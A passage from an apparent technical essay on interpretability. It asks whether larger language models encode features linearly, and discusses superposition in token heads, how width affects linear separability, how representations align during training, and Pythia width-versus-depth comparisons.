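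Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models face the same capacity pressure as small GRUs. Whether they do depends on how many features those models store, and nobody has a reliable count. Shi and colleagues note that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them. Their measure, the number of features a decoder can recover per dimension, depends on the type of decoder, the permitted error and how the feature values are distributed. The number of features in a sparse autoencoder isn't a reliable count either, because researchers choose the autoencoder's size, and it may split one of the model's features into several.

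### Overlapping tokens at every size

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown features by counting tokens. A language model's head, its last step, takes the dot product of the final activation vector with a stored vector for each token, and the results determine each token's probability of coming next. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, many more than the vectors have dimensions.

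Liu and colleagues examined the language model heads of four model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token's vector had a length near zero, so every model represented all its tokens, and their directions had to overlap. They then rescaled the vectors to length one, calculated the dot product for every pair, and averaged the squares. The average was roughly 1/m in a model of width m, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

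By this measure, language models of all sizes use superposition. If the average squared overlap is 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, a typical overlap would be 0.036 in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and 0.025 in the largest, which has 1,600. Overlap decreases gradually with width, and none of the models in this range has enough dimensions to give each token its own.

However, random vectors in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible average is only 1.5 percent below that, so we can learn little from this measurement about how training arranged the tokens. Because the vocabulary stays the same within the GPT-2 family, the number of tokens per dimension must fall from 65 to 31 as the models get wider. Features in earlier layers might not follow this pattern. The head is also designed to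 use dot products, so a study of heads could not find a nonlinear code.

Liu and colleagues also connect overlap to the models' prediction loss. In toy autoencoders that stored every feature, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m, because the error came from squared overlaps. In those that dropped rare features, the loss depended on how common the dropped features were. For the language models, they fitted the part of the loss that depends on size as a power of 1/m and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the exponent of 1 for the toy autoencoders that stored every feature.

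The agreement supports Liu and colleagues' view that interference limits language models, but only indirectly. Wider models are usually deeper, so the researchers have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. If they are right, large models are under capacity pressure and respond to it at least partly through ordinary linear superposition. That would weaken the case for inferring nonlinear codes from capacity pressure.

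### Wide layers separate classes without extra storage

A linear probe can also work better on a wider layer for a reason unrelated to storage, because the groups it has to distinguish may not be linearly separable in the narrower layer. For example, no dot product with a threshold separates points on the horizontal axis, (a, 0), from points on the vertical axis, (0, a), where a is any positive or negative number, because each axis extends in both directions from the origin.

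Now suppose a layer has three neurons with random weights, and each squares its weighted sum. Each neuron then computes (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)², a mixture of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A weighted sum of the three neurons can almost always produce x₁² − x₂², which is positive on the horizontal axis and negative on the vertical one. A linear probe on the neurons therefore separates the groups perfectly, even though the layer has no information that the original two numbers lacked.

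Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, prove a general version for two classes that each fill a subspace of dimension r. They assume squared activations, independent random weights and subspaces that meet only at the origin. A width of order (r³/sin²θ) log(r/δ), where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces, is enough to make the classes linearly separable with probability at least 1 − δ. This width doesn't depend on the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, where they take r to be around 10, the formula gives a width on the order of a thousand.

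Xu and colleagues found in experiments that ReLU layers need similar widths. Classes that were separable before training stayed separable during it. Probes on increasingly wide layers could therefore show rising accuracy even if the networks had never been short of dimensions.

This applies less directly to language models. In a typical transformer, the neurons inside a layer outnumber the dimensions of the vector that passes between layers, and researchers usually probe that narrower vector. Running the same probes on untrained models of each size would be a simple control. If accuracy also rose with width in those models, the trend could not come from how training allocates storage.

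### Alignment during training

In the 13B model, truth had opposite directions in two datasets. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies how a feature comes to have the same direction in different contexts. Its model has two features, shape and colour. The direction for shape is the average activation for squares minus the average for circles, calculated separately for red and blue objects. The cosine of the angle between these two directions, α, is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

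This alignment determines how well a probe transfers. If a probe trained on red objects would misclassify 2.3 percent of blue ones at α = 1, Yang and colleagues' formula gives an error of 16 percent at α = 0.5, 50 percent at α = 0, and nearly 100 percent at α = −1.

They solve the training dynamics exactly for a two-layer network without activation functions. They assume that the output layer is always at its best setting for the current hidden layer. They also assume a symmetry in the data that lets them treat shape, colour and the interaction between the two separately. Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape, with νₓ for the inputs and νᵧ for the targets the network learns to produce. At the end of training,

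α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If νₓ = 1, the raw inputs have no alignment. With νᵧ = 1/4, training ends at α = 1/3. If the targets have no interaction, νᵧ is zero and alignment becomes perfect, however poorly aligned the inputs were.

The formula doesn't contain the width of the hidden layer, and with only two features, crowding can't explain why they fail to align. Adding layers does improve alignment. Larger language models are usually deeper, so depth could make their features look more linear even if the extra width had no effect.

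Yang and colleagues also extend the theory to infinitely wide nonlinear networks, where activation functions make alignment weaker in a layer's outputs than in the weighted sums that go into them. They found signs of the same effect in Gemma 4, a language model, and DINOv3, a vision model, where removing nonlinearities improved both alignment and the transfer of linear probes. The Gemma 4 result shows that a feature can look more or less linear within one trained model, without any change in the model's size.

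Training length may also matter. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps, but took much longer to separate true from false linearly. Two networks of the same width could therefore differ only because one had trained for longer.

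### Separating width from depth and data

Training data can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Both kinds of relation were tested in the same models, so width can't account for the difference. A larger model that was also trained on more text may represent more relations linearly because more of the pairings occurred often enough in its training data.

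Comparisons within the Pythia family avoid this problem because all its models trained on the same text in the same order. Three of them also make it possible to separate width from depth.

| Model | Width | Layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 24 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 24 |

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well probes could read which items a text had linked together. Accuracy was close to chance in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters and between 0.65 and 0.71 in those with a billion or more. Above 1B, it hardly changed with size. Extra depth can't explain the jump between 410M and 1B, because the 1B model has a third fewer layers, though it is twice as wide. The 1.4B model has the same depth as the 410M model and the same width as the 1B model.

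Width is a reasonable explanation for that jump, but the 1B model also has more than twice as many parameters as the 410M model, which may let it do something the smaller model can't. A linear probe can score near chance either because a model stores the information nonlinearly or because it lacks the information. To tell these apart, researchers could run linear, MLP and subtracting probes on the 410M and 1.4B models, then edit the activations to check whether the models use the information the probes find. If a nonlinear probe succeeded on the 410M model where the linear one failed, and both succeeded on the 1.4B model, the encoding would have changed with width. If all the probes failed on the 410M model, it would be more likely that the model had never learned the task.
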